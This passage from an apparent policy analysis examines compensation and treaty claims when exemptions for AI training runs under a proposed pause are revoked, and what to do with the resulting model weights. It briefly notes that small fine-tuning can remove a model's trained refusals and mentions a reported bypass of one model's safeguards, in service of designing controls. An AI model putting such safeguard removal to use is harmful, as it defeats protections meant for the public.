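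The medical exemption would probably fail the same test. It would be personal to the developer, the law would list grounds for revoking it, and the ban on large training runs would already be in force. A developer that bought its chips before the pause could argue that its case is different. But it could still use the chips for permitted work or rent them out, so it would have lost much less than an owner whose property had become useless.

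A permit holder with no right to compensation may still have a right to a hearing. In *American Pelagic*, the government distinguished the two rights and pointed to an earlier case in which an appeals court had treated a fishing permit as property for due process but had not considered compensation. An exemption could therefore entitle its holder to notice and reasons even if the holder could not claim compensation for losing it.

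### Devices that owners had to destroy

The Federal Circuit's *McCutchen v. United States* concerned bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the Justice Department ruled that they counted as machine guns, which a 1986 law had banned. Owners had to destroy them or hand them over by 26 March 2019. The firearms agency had advised for years that bump stocks were legal, but it had warned in its handbook that it could change its position.

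Roy McCutchen and a gun shop destroyed their devices and asked for compensation. The Federal Circuit refused in 2021 because the 1986 law, together with the agency's power to interpret it, had limited their ownership from the beginning. The court did not decide whether the government must pay when it orders people to destroy property for public safety. Judge Wallach would have denied payment on the ground that it need not, according to the Fed Circuit Blog (2021).

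The owners had conceded that the rule was valid, which turned out to hurt them. Reason's *The 5th Circuit Says the ATF Exceeded Its Legal Authority* reports that another appeals court later held that the agency had no power to issue the rule. The Supreme Court agreed in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). A developer that thinks a revocation is unlawful should therefore challenge it while the sealed snapshot still exists, instead of accepting it and seeking only compensation.

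*McCutchen* would help a government defend against a compensation claim for ordering a developer to delete weights only if the law had limited possession of those weights from the start. Miotti's proposed ban on possession would therefore help the government, but the MIRI draft sets no such limit, which would strengthen the developer's claim.

### Model weights as trade secrets

A developer may have a stronger property claim to its weights than to its exemption. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when the law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

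The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, and Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the law told companies how the agency might use their data.

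Secret weights that cost millions of dollars to produce would probably count as trade secrets. If the exemption promised confidentiality and the authority then gave the day-20 snapshot to a rival laboratory, the developer would have a strong claim. But *Monsanto* protects a secret from disclosure and use by others. It gives the owner no right to keep training the model, so it would hardly help a developer that had to stop training but kept its weights. Since the MIRI draft lets the agency request copies of some models, an exemption should specify who may see them and for what purpose.

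### What the medical developer would receive

The possible awards differ widely. Suppose the finished medical model has a 60% chance of being worth $50 million and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is $30 million, and the remaining nine days of training would cost $4.3 million, so on day 20 the project is worth about $25.7 million. The middle column shows the award if it is reduced by a quarter because the developer was partly responsible, perhaps for reporting a dangerous test result two days late.

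| Measure of loss | No fault | Partly at fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wasted spending | $9.6 million | $7.2 million | $0 |
| Lost market value | $25.7 million | $19.3 million | $0 |

If the developer has to keep paying for chips that nobody else will rent, its loss is up to $4.3 million higher under either measure.

An American court would probably award nothing in any of these cases unless a law provided for payment. A German court might require payment for wasted spending when the developer was not at fault. The payment could be less than the full $9.6 million, since the Constitutional Court held that compensation for the lost allowances need not equal their full value. The court also considers how far the owner is responsible for the reasons behind a restriction, which supports reducing an award when the developer is partly at fault.

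For a no-fault revocation, wasted spending is a better measure of compensation than lost market value. An authority can check invoices and chip logs, but an unfinished model's value depends on forecasts that the developer has an incentive to inflate. In *American Pelagic*, the trial court found no rental market for ships like the company's and had to rely on the company's own revenue projections. It calculated $37.3 million for 20 months of lost use, nearly what the ship had cost, although the company had kept the ship throughout.

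Market value also depends on the reason for revocation. A model that can help design a pathogen may have no lawful buyers, in which case the developer has lost little that it was entitled to sell. If the exemption was revoked only because governments lowered the threshold, the model could still be safe and valuable, and the developer would have a better moral claim to its full value. Even then, compensating developers for expected profits would make exemptions very expensive to end.

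Reimbursing wasted spending gives a careless developer more than an efficient one. It also encourages risky runs, since the developer keeps the profit if a run succeeds and the public covers the cost if the authority stops it. Paying 80% of costs, up to the amount in the application, would leave the developer to bear part of the loss. In this case, the developer would receive about $7.7 million.

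The award should exclude the cost of anything the developer can still use. If the pause ends and the developer resumes training from the day-20 snapshot, most of the $9.6 million was not wasted, and the developer should return that part of the award. The German court similarly ruled out double compensation.

### Warnings, waivers, bonds and funds

The exemption can settle many of these questions before training begins, most simply by warning expressly that the authority may revoke it and stating the grounds and the compensation. Similar warnings in the handbook in *McCutchen* and the permit rules in *American Pelagic* helped the government. The warning should still limit revocation to listed grounds, so that the holder keeps its right to a hearing.

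A waiver goes further by making the developer give up compensation claims as a condition of the exemption. *Monsanto* offers some support, since the Supreme Court allowed the government to attach known and reasonable conditions to a benefit that a company sought voluntarily. But American courts limit which constitutional rights the government can make applicants give up in exchange for a permit, so a waiver covering unlawful or malicious revocations might fail. The German companies also waived further legal action, but only after their loss and in return for €2.4 billion.

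A complete waiver of compensation would also discourage the developer from looking for dangerous abilities. A better waiver would cover lost profits but let the developer recover wasted spending when it is not at fault.

A bond protects the public instead of the holder. The medical developer might deposit $1.4 million, 10% of the planned cost, and get the money back if it keeps to the conditions. After a serious breach, the authority could use the money to secure the site and keep the rest as a penalty. A large AI company would hardly notice losing that amount, while a university hospital might struggle to raise it, so the size of the bond should depend on the holder's resources as well as the cost of the run.

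Private insurance could cover no-fault revocations, and insurers might require holders to improve their security. But insurers would have no past claims to base prices on and would have a reason to blame the holder to avoid paying. They would also face many claims at once if governments lowered a threshold.

A public fund avoids the first two problems. Suppose 20 developers hold exemptions like the medical one, each has a 5% chance of a no-fault revocation, and the average payment is $9.6 million. A levy of $480,000 each, the cost of one day's training, would cover the one expected revocation. But if a new threshold ended all 20 runs on day 20, the fund would owe $192 million and have only $9.6 million. It would need a government guarantee for such cases, which seems fair because the government would have caused the losses.

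The fund could also pay for long suspensions. The developer might bear the cost of the first ten days, $4.8 million, as an ordinary risk of holding an exemption. If an independent panel extended the suspension to 30 days, the fund would pay up to $9.6 million for the remaining 20, unless the developer was at fault or had delayed the investigation.

### How payment affects the regulator

Compensation could make officials more willing to stop a training run. Without it, they may hesitate to ruin a company that has done nothing wrong, especially when the evidence is uncertain and a false alarm is likely. An exemption holder that expects reimbursement also has less reason to lobby ministers or fight the order in court.

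An agency that pays compensation from its own budget may avoid revocations it can't afford. If compensation of $9.6 million would cover a year's salaries for its evaluation staff, its director might order another test instead of revoking the exemption, and hope the result is reassuring. Larger claims could deter whole governments from revoking exemptions, and developers could threaten to sue to get weaker conditions.

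Germany's experience is only weak evidence against this fear. The country shut reactors in 2011 despite the risk of large claims, and the Constitutional Court left the closing dates in force while parliament worked out the compensation. But the government acted under intense public pressure after Fukushima, when the final cost was still unknown. An official considering revocation because of one ambiguous test result would have much less political support.

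An authority that pays compensation from its own budget has a financial reason to delay revoking an exemption. A separate fund would remove that reason, but officials who never bear the cost of a revocation may order too many. To guard against this, a government could publish every payment and have an independent body review the decisions behind them each year, without charging the authority for any single case. This would probably deter careless revocations less than a direct charge would, but when a training run is dangerous, it is safer to pay for some unnecessary stops than to give the authority a financial reason to wait.

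## Claims by foreign investors under investment treaties

If the medical developer has a foreign owner, that owner may be able to claim compensation under international law even where national courts would award nothing. States have signed more than 2,500 treaties that protect foreign investors, and most let the investor sue the host government directly. Vattenfall sued Germany under one while its constitutional complaint was still pending.

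### Who can sue, and before whom

An investment treaty protects investments that nationals of one member state make in another. An investor with a complaint takes it to arbitration, usually before three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and the third presides. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group. Neither side can appeal an ICSID award for errors of law or fact, but a committee can annul it on a few narrow grounds.

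*Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) explains that investors can generally enforce awards like judgments of a local court. If a government refuses to pay, the investor can pursue the government's assets in other countries. Spain has resisted a series of awards over its renewable energy reforms, and in August 2025 an Australian court again rejected its objections to enforcement, according to HFW's *International Arbitration Q4 2025* (2026).

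The owner's nationality determines whether there is a claim. An American company cannot use a treaty to sue the United States. The United States and China have no investment treaty, so a Chinese company that owned an American cluster could not sue under one either. But Gáspár-Szilágyi points out in *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost* that 26 of the 27 European Union members have treaties with China. If the medical cluster were in one of those countries, a Chinese owner might have a claim.

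Companies sometimes place a subsidiary in a third country to gain the protection of its treaties, but they have to do so before a dispute is foreseeable. In *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015), the tribunal dismissed a claim over plain cigarette packaging because the group had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when the dispute was already foreseeable.

The claimant also needs an "investment" in the host country. Many tribunals look for a contribution of money or assets, some risk, and a minimum duration, often two years. A foreign company that rented 10,000 chips for 29 days might fail on duration. It would do better to present its whole local business, including its staff, laboratory and data centre, as the investment. The company could then get its claim before a tribunal more easily, but would find it harder to prove that revoking one exemption destroyed the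 investment.

### Expropriation and unfair treatment

Expropriation is the taking of an investor's property. It is direct if the state seizes the property or transfers the title, and indirect if the owner keeps the title but loses most of the use or value. Treaties generally allow expropriation for a public purpose if the state pays for it. To prove indirect expropriation, the investor normally has to show a lasting "substantial deprivation". Lightfoot and colleagues doubt that blocking a website for a week would be enough, so a ten-day suspension of a training run probably would not be enough either.

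The other main claim is that the state failed to give the investor "fair and equitable treatment", which almost 95% of investment treaties promise in some form. The standard covers arbitrary or discriminatory decisions, serious procedural unfairness, and the frustration of legitimate expectations. An expectation is legitimate if the state's own conduct created it and the investor reasonably relied on it. A general hope that the rules will stay the same is not enough. But if the authority told the medical developer in writing that it would renew the exemption after a clean test, and the developer rented more chips because of that, a refusal to renew after a clean test could breach the standard.

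States can answer that they were using their "police powers", the ordinary power to regulate for health, safety and the environment. *Methanex v. United States* (2005) concerned a Californian ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule made for a public purpose and with due process is not expropriation, unless the government had given the investor a specific commitment not to make it. The defence applies mainly to expropriation, but the same facts usually help the state defend against a claim of unfair treatment.

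Some treaties also contain an express exception for security or public health. Without one, a state can still plead necessity under general international law, but it must show that it faced a "grave and imminent peril" and had no other way to deal with it. An authority that could have suspended the medical run would struggle to show that revocation was the only way.

Under a few newer treaties, a government could face claims even before it revokes an exemption. These treaties forbid governments from requiring technology transfer as a condition of doing business. Lightfoot and colleagues think demanding access to an AI company's models or algorithms as a condition of approval might break that rule. The supervised access to training code in the MIRI draft could raise the same problem.

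### Tecmed: a landfill permit that Mexico did not renew

The award in *Tecmed v. Mexico* is the closest parallel to a refusal to renew an exemption. In 1996 Tecmed, a Spanish company, bought a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo at public auction. Its Mexican subsidiary operated the site under a one-year renewable permit. The authorities renewed the permit once, then refused to renew it again in November 1998 and ordered the landfill to close.

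The subsidiary had broken its conditions. IISD's *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2018) lists the regulator's complaints, which included storing waste bound for another site and accepting liquid and infectious waste without a permit. The company had also agreed to move the landfill farther from the city but had not yet done so.

In *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (ICSID, 2003), the tribunal did not believe that the breaches were the real reason for closing the site. Mexican inspectors had responded to them with fines and had not found a danger to health or the environment. The tribunal concluded that local opposition had decided the matter. A state may respond to public opposition, but the tribunal required the burden on the investor to be reasonably proportionate to the aim of the measure. The two largest protests had drawn about 200 and 400 people in a city of almost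 a million, and the tribunal did not consider that a crisis serious enough to justify closing the site without compensation.

Tecmed won its claims of expropriation and unfair treatment. It claimed $52 million and received $5.5 million plus interest, close to what it had spent on the landfill plus two years' profit.

An expiry date is therefore not a complete defence. The terms of Tecmed's permit gave it no right to a third year, but the authorities knew that it had bought a site with a long working life, and they had negotiated a relocation on the understanding that the landfill would stay open until the move. A 45-day exemption for a 29-day training run creates no comparable expectation. The risk of liability would grow if the authority repeatedly renewed a developer's exemption while encouraging it to build a larger data centre.

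The award also contains a much-quoted passage requiring states to act consistently, without ambiguity and with complete transparency. Zachary Douglas, an arbitrator and scholar, has dismissed this as a description of perfect regulation in a perfect world. Many later tribunals have applied a less demanding standard.

### Chemtura: a pesticide that Canada withdrew

Chemtura, an American company, sold Canadian farmers seed treatments containing lindane, an insecticide. In 1998 it agreed, on conditions, to phase them out voluntarily, partly because the United States threatened to keep out Canadian canola grown from treated seed. Canada's pesticide regulator then reviewed the safety of lindane, found an unacceptable risk to workers who handled it, and ended the company's registrations in 2002. The parties to the Stockholm Convention banned lindane in 2009, with an exemption for treating head lice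 and scabies.

Chemtura claimed $100 million, according to UNCTAD's *Chemtura v. Canada*, and lost on every ground in 2010. Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* summarises the tribunal's two reasons for rejecting the expropriation claim. Lindane products were only a small part of the Canadian subsidiary's business, so ending their sale did not substantially deprive Chemtura of its investment. The ban was also a valid use of police powers, because the regulator had acted without discrimination to protect health and the environment.

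The tribunal declined to decide whether the regulator had been right about the science, but it was satisfied that the concern was genuine and that other countries shared it. In 2005, an independent review board had partly accepted Chemtura's criticisms of the procedure. The regulator responded by evaluating lindane again, and the tribunal gave Canada credit for this. Council of Canadians' *Panel dismisses Chemtura’s NAFTA challenge* reports that the company also had to reimburse about $3 million of Canada's costs.

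This is encouraging for an AI authority because Canada did not have to prove that lindane was as dangerous as it feared. The timing is less encouraging, because Canada took about three years to review a chemical that scientists had studied for decades, whereas the authority might have ten days and two evaluations of a kind that did not exist a year earlier.

### India: how far a security defence goes

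In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity and radio spectrum for 12 years to Devas, an Indian start-up with foreign shareholders. In February 2011 the government had Antrix cancel the lease, saying that the armed forces and other public services needed the spectrum. Devas's Mauritian shareholders and Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, brought separate claims under different treaties.

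White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* compares the results of two cases against India. The *Devas* tribunal found that India's essential security interests accounted for 60% of the decision and reduced the damages accordingly. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal rejected the security defence altogether. India was eventually ordered to pay about $111 million in *Devas* and $93 million in *Deutsche Telekom*, plus interest.

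The wording of the treaties explains part of the difference. The Mauritian treaty protected measures "directed to" the protection of essential security interests, and a measure can meet that test even if it goes further than those interests require. The German treaty protected restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for that purpose. India had cancelled the whole lease for both military and civilian reasons, and it could not show that security required cancelling all of it.

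Suppose a government revokes the medical exemption at the end of day 20, partly because of a worrying test and partly to help a domestic competitor. The owner has lost $9.6 million in wasted spending. If a tribunal attributed 60% of the revocation to the safety concern and followed *Devas*, the government would pay about $3.8 million. If it followed *Deutsche Telekom*, the government might pay the full $9.6 million. Such percentages are hard to defend as findings of fact, but they at least allow a state that had a real safety reason to pay less.

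### Huawei v. Sweden

On 20 October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator approved four operators for its auction of 5G frequencies, on the condition that they installed no equipment from the Chinese suppliers Huawei or ZTE. Huawei's request for arbitration, published by italaw, quotes the condition. Operators also had to remove existing Huawei equipment by 2025. Huawei lost in the Swedish courts, where the appeal judges found "a real, current and sufficiently serious threat" to national security, according to Malay Mail (2022).

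In January 2022, Huawei filed an ICSID arbitration claim against Sweden under a 1982 investment treaty. According to UNCTAD's *Sweden*, Huawei alleges unfair treatment, discrimination and indirect expropriation, and seeks 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million). Law.asia's *Huawei v Sweden* reports that one of Sweden's objections is that Huawei owned its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company and that the treaty does not cover such indirect investments.

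The treaty has no explicit security exception, so Sweden must rely mainly on its general power to regulate. The Conversation's *How Chinese companies are challenging national security decisions that could delay 5G* still expects Huawei to face "an uphill battle". The choice of arbitrators may help Sweden a little. The presiding arbitrator, Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, also presided in *Chemtura*, and Sweden appointed Zachary Douglas, the critic of *Tecmed*.

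The hearing ended on 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set a June 2025 deadline for the last submissions on costs. No award had become public by early December 2026. The award will matter for AI because Sweden acted on a predicted risk, without alleging that Huawei had already done anything wrong in its network, and a no-fault revocation would often rest on the same kind of prediction. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that an operator in Denmark has won compensation under national law.

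Huawei was a supplier and did not apply for a 5G licence itself. Revoking an AI exemption could likewise lead to claims from companies other than the holder, such as a foreign cloud provider that built a data centre for the exempted training run. Its claim would usually be weaker, since it could rent the chips to someone else.

### What separates the wins from the losses

| | Tecmed | Chemtura | Devas and Deutsche Telekom |
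|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the state gave | Permit breaches | Risk to workers | Military and other public needs |
| What the tribunal concluded | Local politics decided it | The health concern was genuine | 60% security (Devas); necessity not shown (Deutsche Telekom) |
| Evidence | Fines, but no finding of danger | A scientific review and similar concern abroad | A cabinet decision that mixed several purposes |
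| Procedure | Closure before relocation | Review board and a second evaluation | Months of undisclosed review before cancellation |
| Earlier assurances | Talks assumed the site would stay open | Company had agreed to a conditional phase-out | A signed 12-year lease |
| Result | Investor received $5.5 million | Investor received nothing | Investors received $111 million and $93 million |

Whether the state gave its real reason seems to have mattered most. Mexico could point to real breaches but lost because the tribunal thought they were a pretext. Canada won even though its first review had flaws. Lightfoot and colleagues also observe that tribunals tend to look more closely at whether the state acted fairly than at whether it reached the right result. Written reasons on the day, a second test by another team and a prompt hearing would therefore protect the authority as well as the holder.

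How a tribunal would rule on proportionality is harder to predict. It might ask why the authority revoked the medical exemption when it could have required the developer to go back to the day-7 snapshot. When the authority revokes an exemption, it should record why it rejected milder measures, because an explanation that first appears years later in the government's defence will look invented.

These cases are few, and tribunals do not have to follow one another's decisions. A state can also lose when it had a respectable reason to act. In 2016 Tanzania cancelled a Swedish company's sugar project, citing harm to wildlife. UNCTAD lists an award of $164.6 million to the investor, about three times what the company said it had invested.

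### Would new AI rules be enough for a claim?

Lawyers have only recently begun to apply this case law to AI, and they disagree about how much protection investors have against rule changes. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, stresses that companies have invested in countries with no specific AI law and planned on that basis. If the state then imposes strict rules, it may frustrate their legitimate expectations and open itself to a claim. Eftekhar expects measures such as revoking AI licences to cause disputes.

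Lightfoot and colleagues put more weight on the state's freedom to regulate. In their view, a new rule is not in itself a breach, and investors should expect some regulation. They think claims would probably fail where a state restricts AI because it threatens lives or national security, or because nobody has tested the risks. They see "clear scope" for a claim where a state restricts foreign technology to favour its own companies. Two of the three work for a law firm that might well represent the investors, which makes their caution about claims more persuasive.

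Lightfoot and colleagues have the better argument about exemptions. The holder knows from the beginning that its training run is forbidden without permission, so its expectations can come only from the exemption and what officials said about it. Eftekhar's argument fits companies that built large data centres before a pause. But even they would find it hard to claim in 2026 that regulation came as a surprise, after years of public debate about limiting AI.

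A government could also face claims for regulating too little. Lentner (2025) argues that foreign copyright holders might sue a state that lets AI companies train on their work, since many treaties count intellectual property as an investment. An exemption should therefore not imply that the government has approved the training data for every purpose.

### Three ways to revoke the medical exemption

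Suppose a foreign company owns the medical developer, and an older treaty with a broad promise of fair treatment and no security exception applies.

In the first case, inspectors find the hidden second cluster on day 20 and the authority revokes the exemption for fault. The owner would very probably lose, because it had no legitimate expectation of being allowed to train in secret and the authority can show exactly which condition the owner broke. But *Tecmed* shows that a breach does not justify revocation in every case. If the authority had found only a 3% discrepancy in the compute logs, and had only warned other holders for the same thing, the tribunal might look for another motive for the revocation.

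In the second case, two different tests on day 12 suggest that the model could help design a pathogen, and the authority revokes the exemption although the developer has done nothing wrong. This looks like *Chemtura*, and the state should usually win. The main uncertainty is how a tribunal would treat a chance of danger below 50%. Regulators often act on such odds, and Canada did not have to prove in *Chemtura* that its fears were justified. But a tribunal would want to see that the authority had set its standard before the test and applied it to everyone.

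In the third case, the model passes every test, but a rival government threatens to block an unrelated trade deal unless the run stops. The authority revokes the exemption and cites "safety concerns". The owner would have a strong claim for unfair treatment. An expropriation claim would depend on how much of the business was left. A company set up only for this run might have lost nearly everything, while a large drug maker, like Chemtura, would still have most of its business.

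| Revocation | Expropriation | Unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster | Very unlikely to succeed | Very unlikely, unless the breach was a pretext |
| Two independent alarms | Unlikely | Unlikely if the procedure was fair |
| Political pressure | Possible if little of the business remains | Likely to succeed |
| Lowered threshold | Unlikely | Possible if officials had promised that existing runs could finish |

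Most owners would still hesitate to sue over $9.6 million. Chemtura was ordered to pay costs of almost a third of that sum, on top of its own legal fees, and Huawei has waited nearly five years. Frontier developers with billions of dollars at stake would pose the larger threat.

### The case for protecting investors

Investment treaties address a real problem for foreign owners. A foreign owner cannot vote in the country that revokes its exemption and may not trust the courts there to rule against their own government. Once it has built a data centre, it cannot easily leave, so officials can offer generous terms before construction and change them afterwards. The treaties let the owner take its claim to arbitration, which neither side controls.

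The risk of abuse would be higher under a pause than in most industries, because rival governments on the treaty's council have their own motives to stop a training run. If a domestic court deferred to the government on security, an outside tribunal might be the only body able to find that the stated safety concern was a pretext. Developers who expect fair treatment may also be more willing to train under supervision.

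Governments sometimes pay foreign investors before they bring a claim. Britain paid CGN, a Chinese state-owned company, £100 million when it excluded the company from the Sizewell nuclear project. The payment may have avoided an expropriation claim, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Turning Up the Heat on Tech Investors* (2024).

However, treaty claims add to the risk that the cost of compensation will deter justified revocations. Lightfoot and colleagues report that the Chinese owner of the chip maker Nexperia is threatening the Netherlands with an $8 billion claim over an emergency order. Treaty claims also give foreign owners a remedy that domestic developers lack. A pause treaty could address both problems by setting rules on who decides claims and how much the state pays, without leaving foreign holders unprotected.

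### Whether a pause treaty would override older treaties

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, between states that belong to two treaties on the same subject, the later treaty prevails only where the two are incompatible. A tribunal could easily find the pause and the investment treaty compatible, because the government can stop the training run, as the pause would require, and also compensate the investor, as the investment treaty would require. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), the tribunal held that an international duty to protect the environment did not reduce the compensation due for expropriated land.

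Tribunals reached different results in two cases about European Union law. Romania withdrew investment incentives as it prepared to join the EU, and UNCTAD lists an award of $116.2 million against it in *Micula*. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), however, the tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible for what a binding decision of the European Commission required it to do. A state could cite *Electrabel* if a treaty body's binding order required it to revoke an exemption, but its defence would be weaker if it had voted for the order or had chosen to revoke.

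A pause treaty cannot remove the rights of countries that stay outside it. Five investors, four from the EU and one from Switzerland, took Poland to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in the energy sector. According to the Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award the conditions*, EU law invalidated the award for the EU investors but not for the Swiss one.

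### Drafting remedies

The most reliable remedy is a carve-out in the pause treaty. The parties would agree that no investor may use another treaty to challenge a decision to suspend, revoke or refuse to renew an exemption, or a condition that gives inspectors access to code and weights. The text should state that it prevails over earlier treaties. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea is similarly firm on security. If a government invokes the agreement's security exception, the tribunal must find that it applies.

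A carve-out must also address most-favoured-nation clauses, which entitle an investor to treatment as good as investors from any other country receive. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court held that such clauses can import arbitration rights from another treaty, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different*, although tribunals remain divided. Without an express exclusion, an investor might bring a claim using arbitration rights from a treaty with a country outside the pause.

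A total carve-out would protect politically motivated revocations as well as honest ones. Replacing arbitration with a claims panel under the pause treaty would be fairer. The panel could compensate investors for wasted spending after no-fault revocations, and award more where the stated reason was a pretext. It could employ technical experts and decide within months.

Governments that cannot agree on a carve-out could issue a joint interpretation declaring that good-faith revocation on the listed grounds is neither expropriation nor unfair treatment. The three NAFTA governments used one in 2001 to narrow the meaning of fair treatment. NAFTA made such interpretations binding, but many older treaties do not, and a tribunal may give little weight to one issued after a dispute has begun.

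The authority can also grant the exemption on the condition that investors bring no treaty claims. Of these remedies, only this one reaches owners from countries outside the pause. Its legal force is uncertain, because some lawyers regard treaty rights as belonging partly to the investor's home state. The local developer signs the exemption, but its foreign parent or a holding company further up brings the treaty claim, so the authority should require signatures from every owner with a controlling stake, and new ones whenever control changes.

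## Deciding what happens to the weights

Compensation settles who bears the loss when an exemption ends, but the reviewing authority still has to decide what happens to the model's weights. It can let the holder keep them as ordinary property, limit how the holder uses or trains them, put them in escrow (sealed so that no single party can open them), or have them destroyed. The right choice depends on how the exemption ended and how dangerous the model is.

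### What the holder has

The medical developer ends its run with much more than one file of weights. The sizes below assume two bytes per weight and a common type of optimiser.

| Item | Approximate size | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 400 gigabytes | Running, copying or adapting the model |
| Compressed copy | 100 gigabytes | Running a slightly worse version on fewer chips |
| Daily snapshots | 11.6 terabytes for 29 sets of weights | Running an earlier version, or training from it |
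| Optimiser state | 1.6 terabytes per snapshot | Resuming training exactly where it stopped |
| Fine-tuned versions (given extra training for a task) | Up to 400 gigabytes each | Most of what the original can do, and sometimes more |
| Distilled models (trained on the original's output) | Any size | Some of the original's abilities |
| Training data | 33 terabytes | Training the model again |
| Code and settings | Small | Training the model again |
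| Logs and test results | Varies | Proving what happened |

A rule that covered only "the model" would miss most of this. If the authority destroyed the final weights but overlooked the day-28 snapshot, the developer would lose only one day of training.

Distilled models are the hardest to classify. A small model that learned only about drug interactions may be harmless even if the original model could help design a pathogen. The authority should require a list of every model derived from the original and test each one separately. The authority should nearly always keep the logs, because both sides need them for hearings and compensation claims. However, transcripts containing dangerous answers need the same protection as the weights.

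Organisations also lose track of copies. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room on a US government campus in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, although only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have any. Computer files are easier to copy and forget than a virus, so the holder should record each copy when it makes one.

### How the exemption ended

Suppose the medical developer finishes training on day 29 and the exemption lapses on day 45. The authority allowed the run so that this model would exist, and nothing has gone wrong. Destroying the weights would waste the run, so the lapse should normally end only the permission to train.

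If equipment failures leave the model's training 86% complete when the exemption lapses, the developer has not broken any rule. But the model has not had its final evaluation, and the developer could finish training it in only about four more days on its cluster. The authority therefore has to prevent further training, and to test the model before anyone uses it.

A no-fault revocation can have very different implications for the weights, depending on the reason for it. Two alarms about pathogens are evidence against the particular model, but a lowered threshold isn't, because the model is no more dangerous than it was before.

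When the holder is at fault, the authority also has to consider deterrence. The developer with the hidden second cluster had already exceeded its compute budget by 40% when inspectors arrived. Revoking its exemption would stop the run, but if the developer could keep the weights, it would still benefit from the extra training.

### Letting the holder keep the weights

The MIRI draft has no rule on weights, so its default is ordinary retention. There is a reasonable case for this. The draft leaves existing models above its training limit in use, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using the open-weight ones. If an open-weight model can already do most of what the medical model does, confiscating the medical model protects almost nobody. Retention also requires nothing of the authority and leaves hospitals with a tool they may have come to depend on.

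The objection to letting developers keep the weights is that a pause is meant to hold capabilities roughly where they are, and every exempted model that stays in private hands adds to them. A developer can also lose control of the weights unintentionally. If a well-run site has a 2% chance of a theft each year, and the risks are independent across sites and years, a developer that keeps the weights at one site has an 18% chance of at least one theft over ten years. At five sites, the chance is 64%. The 2% is invented, but any steady risk accumulates as years and sites are added.

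Even the best-funded developers see room to improve the security of their model weights. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei denied that any particular incident had prompted the decision. A university hospital with an exempted model would presumably have weaker defences and might not know how weak they were.

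### Limiting use and further training

A holder could instead keep the weights if it used them only for approved purposes, ran them only at a monitored site, and did no further training. For a finished medical model, this would preserve nearly all the benefit.

A ban on finishing the training is much easier to enforce than a limit on use. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would need two years to do 1e24 FLOP. Finishing the model that is 86% trained takes 1.4e24 FLOP, so a developer secretly using a cluster of that size would need nearly three years. But eight H100s have enough memory to run the model, and two can run the compressed copy, so anyone who took the weights could use them on a cluster too small to be monitored.

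Small amounts of extra training also escape notice. Fine-tuning the medical model on 100 million tokens takes about 1.2e20 FLOP, or roughly two hours on 16 chips with memory-saving methods. That much training can remove a model's trained refusal to answer dangerous questions. So limits on use work only if the weights stay at the approved site.

Anthropic limited access in this way in April 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. This shows that limited use is practical, at least for a company that serves the model from its own computers. In June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards. A voluntary restriction can quickly give way to a wider release, so under an exemption only the authority should be able to relax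 the limits.

What happened next shows how a badly designed limit affects users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order arrived at 5.21 pm and took effect the same day. The government did not detail its concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had judged the demonstrated flaw minor, but suspected that no safeguards could yet be perfect.

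An order that sorted users by nationality ended up cutting off everyone, presumably because the company could not check all its customers overnight. A hospital that used the medical model to check prescriptions could not safely lose access that suddenly. If the authority allows limited use, it should base the limits on purposes and places that the holder can already check, and require the holder to have a tested fallback. Where nobody has found a danger, users should have several months to move to another system.

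### Escrow

If the weights are held in escrow, the developer can resume from the day-20 snapshot should the alarm turn out to be false or governments end the pause, so the $9.6 million already spent on training isn't wasted. An appeals panel can also have the tests repeated on the same weights. The model could be valuable for safety research too, because only a few runs will ever produce a clearly dangerous ability. Researchers would want to know when the ability appeared, which data produced it and why earlier tests missed it, and they could use the answers to design better checkpoints for other exemptions.

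Escrowed weights have to be unsealed for each research project, and a store of every dangerous model from exempted runs would attract both thieves and governments. If the council had only two members, the United States and China, they might someday agree that both needed access to the models. For users, escrow is no better than destruction, because they can't use a sealed model, for example to treat patients.

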